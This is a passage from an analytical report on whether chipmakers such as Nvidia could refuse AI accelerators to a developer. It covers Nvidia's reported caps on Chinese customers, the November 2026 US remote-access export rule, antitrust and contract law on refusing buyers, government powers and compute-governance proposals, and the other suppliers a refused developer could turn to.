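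The developer can't count on the server maker to keep its identity from Nvidia. An order worth $2.6 billion to $2.8 billion would attract attention, and Nvidia would probably ask who was buying. Nvidia can also stop a server maker's deliveries, as Leon reports it did in Southeast Asia in November (*Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*).

The building is the biggest risk under the stated rule. The developer needs about 100 megawatts and liquid cooling by the time the racks are ready. If the power arrives on August 1, two months after the latest quoted delivery date, Nvidia could give the racks to another customer in June. Huang didn't say whether a customer that loses its turn returns to the front of the queue when its site is ready. If the developer had to rejoin at the back with the same lead times, its first racks would arrive between November 7, 2027 and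 January 30, 2028. A two-month delay in the building could therefore delay its first racks by up to eight months.

A new owner can reduce that risk by giving Nvidia a forecast well before it orders, along with proof that its power and cooling will be ready. It may also be able to take the racks in stages as parts of the building open. The owner doesn't need a personal relationship with Huang for any of this, but Nvidia has to accept its evidence.

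The market may be turning in newcomers' favor, since sellers with unsold machines have less reason to care how well they know a buyer. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in recent weeks. The hourly rent for a B300 fell about 7 percent in a month, to $7.19, according to Faisal, after the November export rules left some sellers with unsold chips. But the excess so far seems to be mostly B300s, and manufacturers were still quoting long waits for new orders in late November.

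The developer could also ask Nvidia for financial support, such as a guarantee for its building. That would make the project easier to fund and give Nvidia a stake in its being finished on time. But Nvidia could attach conditions, as it reportedly did with cloud providers in its July program. The support would therefore give Nvidia a new form of influence over a developer that wants its own cluster so that no supplier can cut it off.

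## When have chipmakers refused, capped or withdrawn supply?

In November 2026, Nvidia and its sellers cut back supply to companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Early in the month, Nvidia reportedly capped the Chinese share of its cloud partners' new business. After the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules on November 19, Nvidia reportedly stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and sellers of its chips told neoclouds they wouldn't supply any company with Chinese customers. Orders stopped within days. But these decisions depended on where buyers and their customers were based, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a chipmaker would cut off a developer for unsafe conduct.

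### Nvidia's 51 percent rule

The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent those chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule from October 2023 covered chips shipped to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule left unclear whether this included renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Tencent has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 accelerators in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

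Nvidia drew up a list of authorized buyers, cutting their number in Asia by more than half. This pushed more Chinese companies toward renting, so Nvidia then limited rentals. On November 3, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers. The limit applied worldwide, but only to new contracts. Nvidia also began requiring Southeast Asian providers to use its tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, if they wanted to become official cloud partners.

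The evidence for the 51 percent rule comes from five unnamed people, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Nvidia's sales and regional teams reportedly gave the instruction verbally, and Nvidia hasn't published a written version. Outsiders can't easily verify a spoken rule, and a cloud provider that loses its supply has no written rule to cite if it objects.

Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the rule when the news agency AFP asked. It said in a statement that US policy "encourages" cloud providers to take business from "everywhere they can", which is hard to reconcile with a cap on Chinese customers. By late November, CNBC was describing the limit as Nvidia's stated position. As Singh relays it, Nvidia "had said" that it wouldn't sell to companies that rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese customers. CNBC may have meant what Nvidia told its partners rather than a public announcement.

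The cap could hurt even cloud providers that follow it. A Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. A provider that can't find enough has to leave machines idle or buy fewer.

### The Commerce Department's November rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on November 16. As an interim final rule, it took effect on November 19, before BIS had considered public comments. According to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries.

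The main new provision requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center outside the United States if the sender knows that the data center gives, or will give, certain companies more than a set amount of computing power. These are companies that are based, or whose parent company is based, in China, Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. The rule's text doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there haven't been exported.

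BIS sets the limit at 12 million points of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's maximum speed adjusted for the size of the numbers it works with. BIS doesn't convert this into hardware, but the National Law Review estimates that a B300 has about 54,000 points. At that rate, a data center crosses the limit when it gives these companies access to 223 B300s, or 28 standard servers. Four GB300 racks also exceed it. For the older H100 and H200, the limit is 758 accelerators.

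These numbers are small for companies that train large models. A cluster of 50,000 B300s is 225 times the limit, and Tencent's 100,000 accelerators would be more than 130 times the limit even if they were all H100s. A data center can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work among several sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of sites that share work.

The second provision requires a license to supply chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS exempts buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States if the supplier files monthly reports, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Oracle, an American company, could therefore bring chips into Malaysia without this license but would still need a license to rent more than 12 million points of computing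 power there to Tencent. Suppliers also need a license for the United Arab Emirates unless every company in the transaction has prior approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

A third provision covers companies that design their own chips. Factories and packaging companies need a license to deliver certain advanced chips unless BIS recognizes the designer as approved or authorized. Designers in some countries, notably Israel, can't qualify as authorized and face immediate disruption unless they already had approval. The provision could also affect a developer that designs its own accelerator to avoid Nvidia, depending on where it is based.

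### The February 17 deadline

A data center that already provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies and wants to continue must get a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19. BIS didn't define "significant", but WilmerHale thinks it probably means the limit of 12 million points. Public comments close on January 19, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so BIS would have 29 days to change the rule in response before the license deadline.

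The rule can also apply to chips installed before the rule took effect. If a data center abroad starts using its chips to serve Chinese companies above the limit, it needs BIS's permission, even though the chips never move. This is a change from May, when BIS (2026) issued guidance that legitimate data center operators could keep using their existing chips until further notice.

A chipmaker can stop a shipment, but it has no comparable legal power over how an owner uses delivered machines. Nvidia's reported 51 percent rule also affects installed machines, because it limits cloud partners' new contracts to rent them out. But Nvidia would probably have to enforce its rule by withholding future chips, while the government's rule has the force of law. A data center operator that doesn't serve the companies covered by either rule can keep using its machines as before.

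BIS also claims that the 2023 rule already contained part of this restriction, requiring a license if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data center, with more than half of its computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Nvidia's reported 51 percent rule came two weeks before BIS published this interpretation. Nvidia may have known how officials read the old rule, or it may have chosen half as a natural limit.

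Nvidia reportedly applied its cap to all of a provider's Chinese business together, while the wording of BIS's test seems to concern one company's share of one data center. A provider that rented an entire building to a single Chinese company would fail BIS's test, but it could still meet Nvidia's cap if it had enough other customers elsewhere.

### Halted shipments and a ban on Chinese renters

Nvidia halted server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries in the week after the rule took effect, three people with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times. They didn't know whether the halt was temporary, and Nvidia declined to comment. CNA republished the story as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*.

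The rule required a license for most buyers in these countries but didn't require Nvidia to stop shipping. Shipments already on their way could continue if they arrived within 30 days. Sellers had no clear instructions for getting a license, and one cloud executive told the Financial Times that the result was "sheer chaos in the region". Nvidia may have paused all shipments to avoid selling to the wrong buyer. If the halt also covers American companies with data centers in these countries, it goes beyond the rule, which exempts them from the new country license.

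The Commerce Department also put one company, the cloud provider Megaspeed, on its Entity List, so suppliers now need a license to send it goods covered by American export rules, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed had leased Nvidia chips to Chinese companies and was at the center of the scandal that led to Huang's brief resignation. The Justice Department is investigating whether it broke export rules.

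On November 26, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that sellers of Nvidia chips had told neoclouds they wouldn't supply GPUs if the neoclouds rented any of the computing power to Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, notes that this goes further than Nvidia's own limit. Nvidia didn't immediately respond to CNBC's questions.

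The table compares the limits for a neocloud with 10,000 B300s in one data center outside the United States. It assumes that the neocloud signs only new contracts and that Nvidia measures its cap by the number of accelerators.

| Limit | B300s it could rent to Chinese companies |
|---|---|
| BIS's reading of the 2023 rule | 5,000 to any one company without a license |
| Nvidia's reported 51 percent rule | 4,900 in total |
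| November 2026 rule | 222 in total without a license |
| Sellers' reported ban | None |

The maximum fell from thousands of accelerators to none in about three weeks, though the sellers, not the government, decided on the final cut.

### How strong is the evidence?

The government's rule is official and public, but accounts of what Nvidia and its sellers did rest on unnamed people.

| Event | Evidence | What is still uncertain |
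|---|---|---|
| 51 percent rule, reported November 3 | Five unnamed people, via the Financial Times | Whether Nvidia has refused anyone for breaking it |
| Shorter list of authorized Asian buyers, and tracking | Tom's Hardware | How Nvidia chose the remaining buyers |
| New export rule, effective November 19 | Published by BIS | How BIS will decide on licenses |
| Shipment halt, reported in late November | Three unnamed people, via the Financial Times | How long it will last |
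| Ban on Chinese renters, reported November 26 | Two unnamed people, via CNBC | How many sellers have adopted it |

Nvidia didn't dispute any of the three anonymously sourced reports when journalists asked about them. In August it had quickly denied pausing its program of support for neoclouds, so its silence is weak evidence that the later reports are broadly right. But Nvidia could also have had a reason not to deny a false report, because American lawmakers wanted tighter limits on Chinese access and would have criticized a denial.

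### What happened to the chips and the market

Many of the B300s now up for resale were originally meant for data centers serving Chinese companies. Asian data centers also began seeking American customers, according to Stan. Refusing to supply one group of buyers therefore made some hardware available to others almost immediately.

A few thousand accelerators is a large order for a small buyer but a small share of the market. At Nvidia's estimated 2026 output of 22,500 a day, 5,000 B300s would be about five hours of production.

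The rule may also have caused part of the recent 7 percent fall in B300 rents. Chinese companies were the biggest customers of many Southeast Asian data centers, so losing them could leave much more capacity empty than the resales suggest. But rents could also have fallen for other reasons, since investors were already worried about AI demand. The fall is small compared with the rise since the chip's introduction, which Kress put at more than 60 percent.

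The effect on neocloud shares is harder to measure. Singh reports that they came under renewed pressure in late November but links this to doubts about whether the AI boom can last. Huang's resignation and return also moved these shares sharply that month, so we can't tell from their prices how much the supply restrictions cost.

The restrictions may have done the most damage to financing. Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore, planned to rent computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. According to CNA, some bankers who had agreed to finance the project stopped issuing about $500 million in credit after Nvidia halted shipments, and ByteDance might drop the deal. At the rumored price of $3.7 million to $4.0 million for a GB300 rack, $500 million would buy about 9,000 to 9,700 accelerators. Even if Nvidia resumes shipments soon, Aolani may need to find new lenders and a new main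 customer before it can pay for its machines.

Nvidia seems to have lost little. It raised its growth forecast the same week BIS announced the rule. Its Singapore subsidiary recorded $104 billion of revenue in 2025, but that figure includes some sales in Taiwan and China and doesn't measure how much hardware stayed in Southeast Asia.

### Why sellers refused more than the rule required

The halt worked quickly because server makers can't build the machines without Nvidia's chips. Nvidia told the server makers to stop, and they told their customers. Nvidia can therefore refuse buyers it has never dealt with directly, as long as the server makers obey.

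The sellers' ban has a different explanation, a new BIS rule. Suppose a neocloud in Europe orders 1,000 B300s from a server maker. The server maker must ask how the neocloud checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of them. If the neocloud won't or can't answer, BIS presumes that the server maker knows about a violation, unless the server maker resolves the doubt before shipping. The server maker must also warn the neocloud that starting to serve Chinese companies above the limit later would require permission.

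The checks must go beyond the neocloud's direct customers. A company in France could rent the machines to train a model for a company in China, and Holland & Knight reports that BIS counts this as access for the Chinese company. Under these rules, a server maker takes on a lot of work and legal risk to let a neocloud rent even 200 B300s to Chinese customers. With other buyers waiting for the same machines, refusing any neocloud that has Chinese customers is simpler.

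A government can therefore get sellers to refuse many more buyers than its rule requires, if it makes them responsible for their customers' conduct while goods are scarce. This is useful for cutting off a whole group of buyers, but less useful for stopping a single developer, because sellers will also drop lawful buyers who are expensive to check.

### Refusals by nationality and by conduct

None of these refusals was a response to how a developer trained, tested or secured its models. An American developer with a poor safety record would have faced no new obstacle under the November rule when buying racks for a site in the United States. It might have benefited, since suppliers were looking for American buyers.

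Sellers can check a buyer's nationality in company records, although ownership is harder to trace through several companies. BIS also gave them a number to check and set penalties for ignoring it. Sellers have no similar test for safety. A server maker has little expertise to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough, and the developer would probably dispute its judgment. The seller would need someone else, such as Nvidia or a regulator, to make a decision that named the developer.

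Megaspeed's listing is the closest example of that. The Commerce Department named one company, and every supplier covered by American export rules then needed a license to serve it. Sellers didn't have to investigate Megaspeed or agree with each other to refuse it. But the suspicions about Megaspeed concerned exports to China, which the department already regulates, and suppliers could cite the government list if Megaspeed complained.

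## Who can make a chipmaker refuse a buyer, and what does the law allow?

In the United States, Nvidia can lawfully refuse almost any buyer if it decides alone. Agreeing with AMD or another chipmaker to refuse the same developer would probably break antitrust law unless the government had formally approved the agreement. The government can order chipmakers to refuse foreign buyers, but its power to stop an American company from buying AI chips for an American site is largely untested.

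### Nvidia's right to choose its customers

Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list by June 2025, about 17 months before the Commerce Department added the company to the Entity List, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments cited in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and had asked Nvidia for sales records, so Nvidia had good reason to think the government was concerned about the company. But NPR's timeline includes no order to stop selling.

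American law has allowed companies to refuse buyers for more than a century. In United States v. Colgate (1919), the Supreme Court considered a soap maker that refused to sell to dealers who cut its prices. The Court held that a company may choose its customers, and may announce in advance when it will refuse to sell, if it has no "purpose to create or maintain a monopoly".

That exception matters for a company as dominant as Nvidia. In Aspen Skiing (1985), the owner of three of the four ski mountains in Aspen ended a long-running joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against it because it had given up profitable sales to hurt a competitor. But in Trinko (2004), the Court rejected a claim that Verizon had illegally given rival phone companies poor access to its network, and it described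 Aspen Skiing as near the outer limit of liability.

A developer that only buys chips doesn't compete with Nvidia in selling them, so neither case would help it much. It would have a better claim if Nvidia refused to sell to it because it also bought accelerators from AMD or Google. In 1951 the Supreme Court ruled against a dominant Ohio newspaper that refused advertisers who also bought time on a local radio station. A developer could also argue that Nvidia had refused it to protect OpenAI or Anthropic, in which Nvidia has invested. But after Trinko it would have to show that Nvidia was close to monopolizing AI models as well as chips, which would be hard when Nvidia holds only minority stakes in those companies.

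European law is stricter. Article 102 of the EU treaty bans abuse of a dominant position, and in United Brands (1978) the EU's top court held that a dominant banana supplier couldn't cut off a long-standing customer whose orders were normal. A newcomer has less protection. The same year, the court found no abuse when BP cut deliveries to an occasional customer more sharply than to its regular ones during the 1973 oil crisis. A company placing its first order for 50,000 accelerators resembles BP's occasional customer, but once it owns an Nvidia cluster and orders spare parts or a second cluster, it starts to look like a regular customer.

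Safety would be a weak defence in Europe if Nvidia relied only on its own judgment. Hilti, which made nail guns, claimed that it had obstructed rival makers of nails because their products were dangerous. In 1991 an EU court replied that a dominant company shouldn't act on its own initiative to eliminate products it considers dangerous when public authorities exist to do that. A court might treat Nvidia more gently because it would be refusing a customer rather than harming competitors, as Hilti was. Nvidia would still have a much stronger defence if it could point to a regulator's finding about the developer.

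Nvidia's right to refuse also covers only its own sales, so to cut a developer off it would need server makers and neoclouds to refuse too. When a supplier and its resellers agree on whom the resellers may serve, American courts treat the agreement as a possible restraint of trade and weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. Nvidia would have to defend a ban on one developer, and probably could if it had a good reason. A refusal by Nvidia alone is legally safer but easier to evade.

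### Orders that a seller has already accepted

Once a seller has accepted a purchase order, backing out is a breach of contract. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Commercial Code's rules for sales of goods. Section 2-615 excuses a seller from delivering on time if an event that both sides had assumed wouldn't happen makes delivery impracticable. If the event destroys only part of the seller's capacity, the seller must divide what remains among its customers in a way that is "fair and reasonable".

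Suppose a seller has contracts for a million accelerators, including 50,000 for a new owner, and an earthquake leaves it able to make only 800,000. If it cuts every order by the same percentage, the new owner gets 40,000. But the code lets the seller include regular customers who haven't signed contracts yet. If they want another 250,000, each customer gets 64 percent of its order, and the new owner's share falls to 32,000.

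Ordinary scarcity probably doesn't trigger the duty to allocate fairly, because chip sellers already know about the shortage when they accept orders. The duty also doesn't help newcomers, since the code doesn't require sellers to reserve supply for buyers without contracts.

A buyer whose seller breaks a contract can buy replacements and claim the extra cost. If it can't find any, it can ask a court to order delivery. Large supply contracts often limit these remedies, and a lawsuit could easily take longer than waiting for a new order. A developer that wants protection in case the seller later decides not to deliver has to negotiate fixed delivery dates and heavy penalties into the contract.

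A government order is a seller's best legal excuse for not delivering. Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code protects a seller that complies in good faith with a government regulation, even if a court later strikes the regulation down. It's less clear that the section would protect a seller that stopped more deliveries than the regulation required, as Nvidia may have done in Southeast Asia.

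### The antitrust inquiries into Nvidia

The US Justice Department is examining how Nvidia treats its customers. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the inquiry, which began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. Officials have asked about Nvidia's acquisitions and investments, and whether it has pressured customers. They have also explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered larger allocations of AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip startup whose technology Nvidia licensed in 2025.

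The allocation question matters most to a new owner. If Nvidia gave more chips to buyers of its other products, a company that ordered only accelerators could have lost its place to one that ordered later. That would contradict Huang's claim that Nvidia serves customers in order. The Justice Department has not found that Nvidia did this, and many of its inquiries end without a lawsuit.

The inquiry seems to have widened in the autumn of 2026. In September, *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) cited a New York Times report that officials were asking whether the companies had structured the $17 billion Groq license to avoid antitrust review. On November 12, hours after Huang resigned, the news site Semafor reported an antitrust investigation focused on Nvidia. Semafor didn't say what the investigation covered, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia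 Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*, so it may be the inquiry Reuters had already described.

French competition officials raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023. In a June 2024 opinion on generative AI, the French authority voiced concern about the industry's dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. The opinion wasn't a ruling against Nvidia, but Reuters reported the next month that the authority was preparing charges. In December 2024, the European Commission cleared Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai. Reuters reported the same month that the Commission was asking customers and rivals about Nvidia's sales practices.

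Of these cases, only China's directly concerns a duty to supply. When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, China's market regulator approved the deal on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024, and in September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antimonopoly law and the terms of that approval. American export controls forbid many of the sales that China expected Nvidia to make, so Nvidia can't fully satisfy both governments.

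None of these inquiries would stop Nvidia from refusing to supply a developer now. But a developer it refused could complain to officials who are already looking for evidence that Nvidia pressures its customers, and Nvidia's lawyers would know that.

### Could chipmakers agree to refuse the same developer?

An agreement among chipmakers to refuse a buyer would be more effective than a refusal by Nvidia alone, and much riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In Klor's (1959), a small San Francisco appliance store claimed that a larger neighbor had persuaded manufacturers and distributors not to sell to it. The Supreme Court held that such a boycott would be illegal even if the victim was so small that losing it hardly affected the market.

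Good intentions have been a poor defense in antitrust cases. In Radiant Burners (1961), a heater manufacturer alleged that gas companies refused to supply gas to customers whose heaters hadn't passed an industry association's tests. It claimed that the tests its heater had failed weren't objective and that its competitors helped run them. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. In 1978, the Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures.

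A joint safety cutoff would closely resemble Radiant Burners, because chipmakers would agree on a test of developers' conduct and then withhold chips, which every developer needs, from those that fail. They could reduce the legal risk by having independent experts apply a published standard, and since 1985 the Supreme Court has been more willing to weigh the benefits of some joint refusals. But the Court has been least forgiving when the companies involved control something the victim can't do without, as Nvidia, AMD and Google clearly do.

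Chipmakers could still reach the same result separately. If Nvidia announced that it wouldn't supply a developer, and AMD read the news and decided on its own to do the same, they would have no agreement. A phone call asking AMD to follow would be evidence of one. Chipmakers may also lobby jointly for a government ban, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law doesn't punish companies for petitioning the government.

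Companies could lawfully agree to refuse a buyer with the government's help. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing goods needed for national defense, gives companies an antitrust defense for voluntary agreements made at the president's request and under official supervision. Officials used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. Using it to withhold accelerators from a dangerous developer would stretch the law.

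Nvidia and five other companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, which the Associated Press described as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of those terms concerns who may buy chips, so the accord doesn't require a chipmaker to refuse a buyer.

### What the American government can order

Export controls are the government's strongest tool. The Commerce Department can require a license for sales to a whole country, as it did for five countries in November, or to one company, as it did for Megaspeed. It can also impose the requirement by letter, as it did in April 2025 for Nvidia's sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet earlier limits on sales to China. The sales stopped.

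These controls apply when chips leave the United States, move between foreign countries or change hands abroad. Under the November rule, whether they apply also depends on who uses a foreign data center. They don't cover an American developer that buys racks to install in Ohio. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* notes that even Chinese companies can still lease data centers in the United States.

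The Defense Production Act lets the president require a US company to fill defense orders ahead of all others, and it protects the company from claims by customers whose deliveries are late as a result. If the Pentagon used this power to order 200,000 accelerators, Nvidia would need about nine days of its 2026 output to fill the order. Other customers would wait about nine days longer, but none would be cut off.

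The president can also allocate scarce goods. Commerce Department regulations allow orders that reserve part of a company's output, direct a company to take or avoid a particular action, or cap how much of a material can go to a given use. A cap on accelerators for training frontier models would come close to a supply refusal.

Such an order could be challenged in court. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. That test suits a shortage in which the military can't get chips, but it fits poorly when the government only wants to keep them from a particular developer. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

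### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act passed the House in January 2026 but not the Senate. It would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled chips through the cloud. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, by mid-November the bill had been stalled in the Senate for more than ten months, with about 31 calendar days left before the Senate adjourned. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

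According to Singh, Nvidia has warned customers that the bill would give the government broader control over cloud services and could expose providers and their customers to legal action. The bill would give Commerce firmer legal ground for rules like the November one, but it wouldn't help against an American developer using machines in the United States.

The proposed GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final law in December. Nvidia opposed the act, arguing that the company never deprives American customers to serve the rest of the world.

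The rules for the H200 keep a weaker form of the idea. In January 2026, Commerce agreed to consider licenses for H200 sales to China if the exporter certifies that the sales won't delay American orders. The rule also limits sales to China to half the volume sold to American customers. These conditions have had little chance to matter, since licensed H200 sales to China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the July quarter, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia*.

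Rules giving American buyers priority would make it harder for a chipmaker to refuse an American developer. A chipmaker that wanted to sell to China would have to account for unfilled American orders, and a developer it had refused could cite its own unfilled order.

### What refusing a buyer costs Nvidia

The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Faisal, who doesn't explain how Jefferies reached the figure. That would be 7 to 9 percent of data-center revenue if Nvidia's total revenue reaches about $720 billion in fiscal 2028 and data centers still provide 93 percent of it. *Nvidia vor den Zahlen* reports a similar estimate from the UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri, that export controls put up to 10 percent of total revenue at risk.

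Nvidia's forecast suggests a much smaller loss than Jefferies estimates. UDN reports that Nvidia had already accounted for the rule when it raised its growth forecast to 75 percent. A smaller loss is plausible as long as other customers are waiting for the chips, but the Jefferies estimate would be more realistic in a glut.

Refusing a buyer costs a chipmaker more when nobody else can use the chips. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), Huang said that Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion after the H20 ban and gave up $15 billion of sales. Unlike the H20, GB300 racks are standard products that another customer would take within days.

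Nvidia's investments give it a stronger reason to hesitate before refusing a developer it has a stake in. Business Today's *US China chip war escalates* cites a Jefferies figure of $61 billion for Nvidia's equity investments. OpenAI and Anthropic account for up to $40 billion of what Nvidia has reportedly agreed to invest. The gross profit on an order for 50,000 accelerators is at most about $2.1 billion. If a refusal made those two stakes fall in value by a little over 5 percent, Nvidia would lose as much on the shares as on the sale. Nvidia has the opposite incentive when the buyer competes with OpenAI and Anthropic.

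Refusals could also send customers to rivals. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) argues that tighter financing for neoclouds pushes Nvidia back toward hyperscalers, which design their own chips. Some AI labs, including OpenAI, also work on chips, and an openly hostile refusal would encourage others to do so.

Huang has opposed most government limits on sales. He told Stratechery that a Biden-era rule limiting exports worldwide was "exactly wrong" for America, and that shutting Nvidia out of China would help a Chinese rival grow. Nvidia still obeys controls once they take effect. CNA reported that people who spoke to the Financial Times saw little sign that Huang's return would soften Nvidia's enforcement of the November rule.

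Nvidia would therefore be unlikely to refuse a large, solvent American developer on its own initiative, even though it could afford to. A government order would remove most of the legal risk and spread the commercial cost among all chipmakers. But the government has mixed motives too. It reportedly plans to name Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 20 other companies "national AI champions" and give them faster export licenses and support abroad. Officials would find it awkward to cut off chips to a developer they had just promoted.

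### Proposals to check large buyers

The best-known case for using chips to govern AI is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). It argues that computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms because large amounts of it are easy to detect and measure, sellers can withhold it, and only a few companies make the chips. It discusses an international registry of AI chips, reports on very large training runs, and requiring several parties to approve a risky run. It also warns that these measures could invade privacy and concentrate control, and advises governments to leave small users alone.

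The United States had already taken a step toward a registry. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second and fast enough connections between its machines. Buyers didn't need permission. Based on the performance that export lawyers assign to the B300, a cluster of 50,000 of these chips would have reached 1.7 to 3.4 times the threshold, depending on numerical precision. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

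The AI Diffusion Rule, issued that same month, would have gone further by requiring licenses for large purchases in most countries. It capped each country in a middle tier at 790 million TPP, the unit of chip performance used in export controls, through 2027. Fifty thousand B300s would have used more than three times one country's cap, although approved companies could have exceeded it. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and the Commerce Department formally repealed it in November 2026, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

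Its replacement relies more on checks by sellers and cloud providers. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, quoted in Mint's *People react to US AI chip curbs that threaten data centre boom*, expects data centers in Southeast Asia to face heavy "Know Your Customer's Workload" requirements. The November rule concerns Chinese access, but a cloud company that can trace its customers' owners and measure their use could use the same methods to enforce other limits.

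The strictest proposals come from people who want to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. Governments would track new AI chips from the factory and require clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents to operate in monitored facilities. The treaty would need far more political agreement than exists now, since the two countries are still disputing chip exports.

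A narrower option is a license for domestic purchases above a high threshold. The government would decide which developers were unsafe, so chipmakers wouldn't have to make that judgment or agree among themselves. Congress would probably need to pass a law requiring the license. A 60-day review could add little delay, because it would end within even the shortest quoted GB300 wait of 14 weeks if the buyer applied on the day it ordered.

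Such a license would be easy to evade if it applied to each order separately. The Diffusion Rule exempted purchases of up to about 1,700 H100s, and a buyer could split an order for 50,000 into 30 of that size under different company names. To prevent this, regulators would have to trace who owned each buyer and add up purchases by owner, using sales records from every chipmaker and server maker.

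## Can a refused buyer get accelerators elsewhere?

If only Nvidia refused to sell to a developer, the developer could probably still buy 50,000 frontier accelerators, most likely from AMD and possibly from Google. If AMD and Google refused too, it could buy a company that already has a cluster, or design its own chip, which would take years. It would have no other way to own tens of thousands of frontier accelerators.

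The table compares the routes for a developer that starts looking in December 2026. The waits are rough estimates, mostly based on recent deals.

| Route | Could it supply 50,000 frontier accelerators? | Wait for the first machines | Who could still block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes, behind larger customers | 5 to 13 months | AMD, TSMC |
| Google's TPUs | Possibly | 9 months or more | Google, Broadcom, TSMC |
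| Custom chip through Broadcom | Yes | 2 years or more | Broadcom, TSMC |
| Chinese chips | No | Unclear | American and Chinese governments |
| Resale | A few thousand at a time | Weeks | Current owners and their lenders |
| Buying a company with a cluster | Yes | Several months | Shareholders, lenders, regulators |
| Workstation cards | No, they are much weaker | Up to a year or more | Nvidia |
| Illegal diversion | Very unlikely | Unknown | Governments, Nvidia |
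| Renting from a neocloud | Yes, but the developer owns nothing | Depends on spare capacity | The neocloud, Nvidia |

### The largest deals with Nvidia's rivals

The biggest buyers order accelerators by the gigawatt of power the machines will use. AMD (2026) announced in July that it will supply the AI developer Anthropic with up to 2 gigawatts of its newest accelerators, the MI450 series, in its Helios rack. AMD had already signed 6-gigawatt deals with OpenAI and Meta, according to The Business Times' *Broadcom sees over US$100 billion in AI chip sales by 2027*.

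Anthropic is also the largest known buyer of TPUs outside Google. It gets many of them through Broadcom, an American company that turns customers' chip designs into products a factory can make. The Decoder's *Anthropic places $21 billion order for Google chips via Broadcom* describes Anthropic's main purchase of 2025. The 2026 deals are much larger, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

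| Year | Supplier and customer | Size | First machines | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AMD and OpenAI | 6 GW | 2026 | The Business Times |
| 2025 | Google and Anthropic | Up to 1 million TPUs | 2026 | The Decoder |
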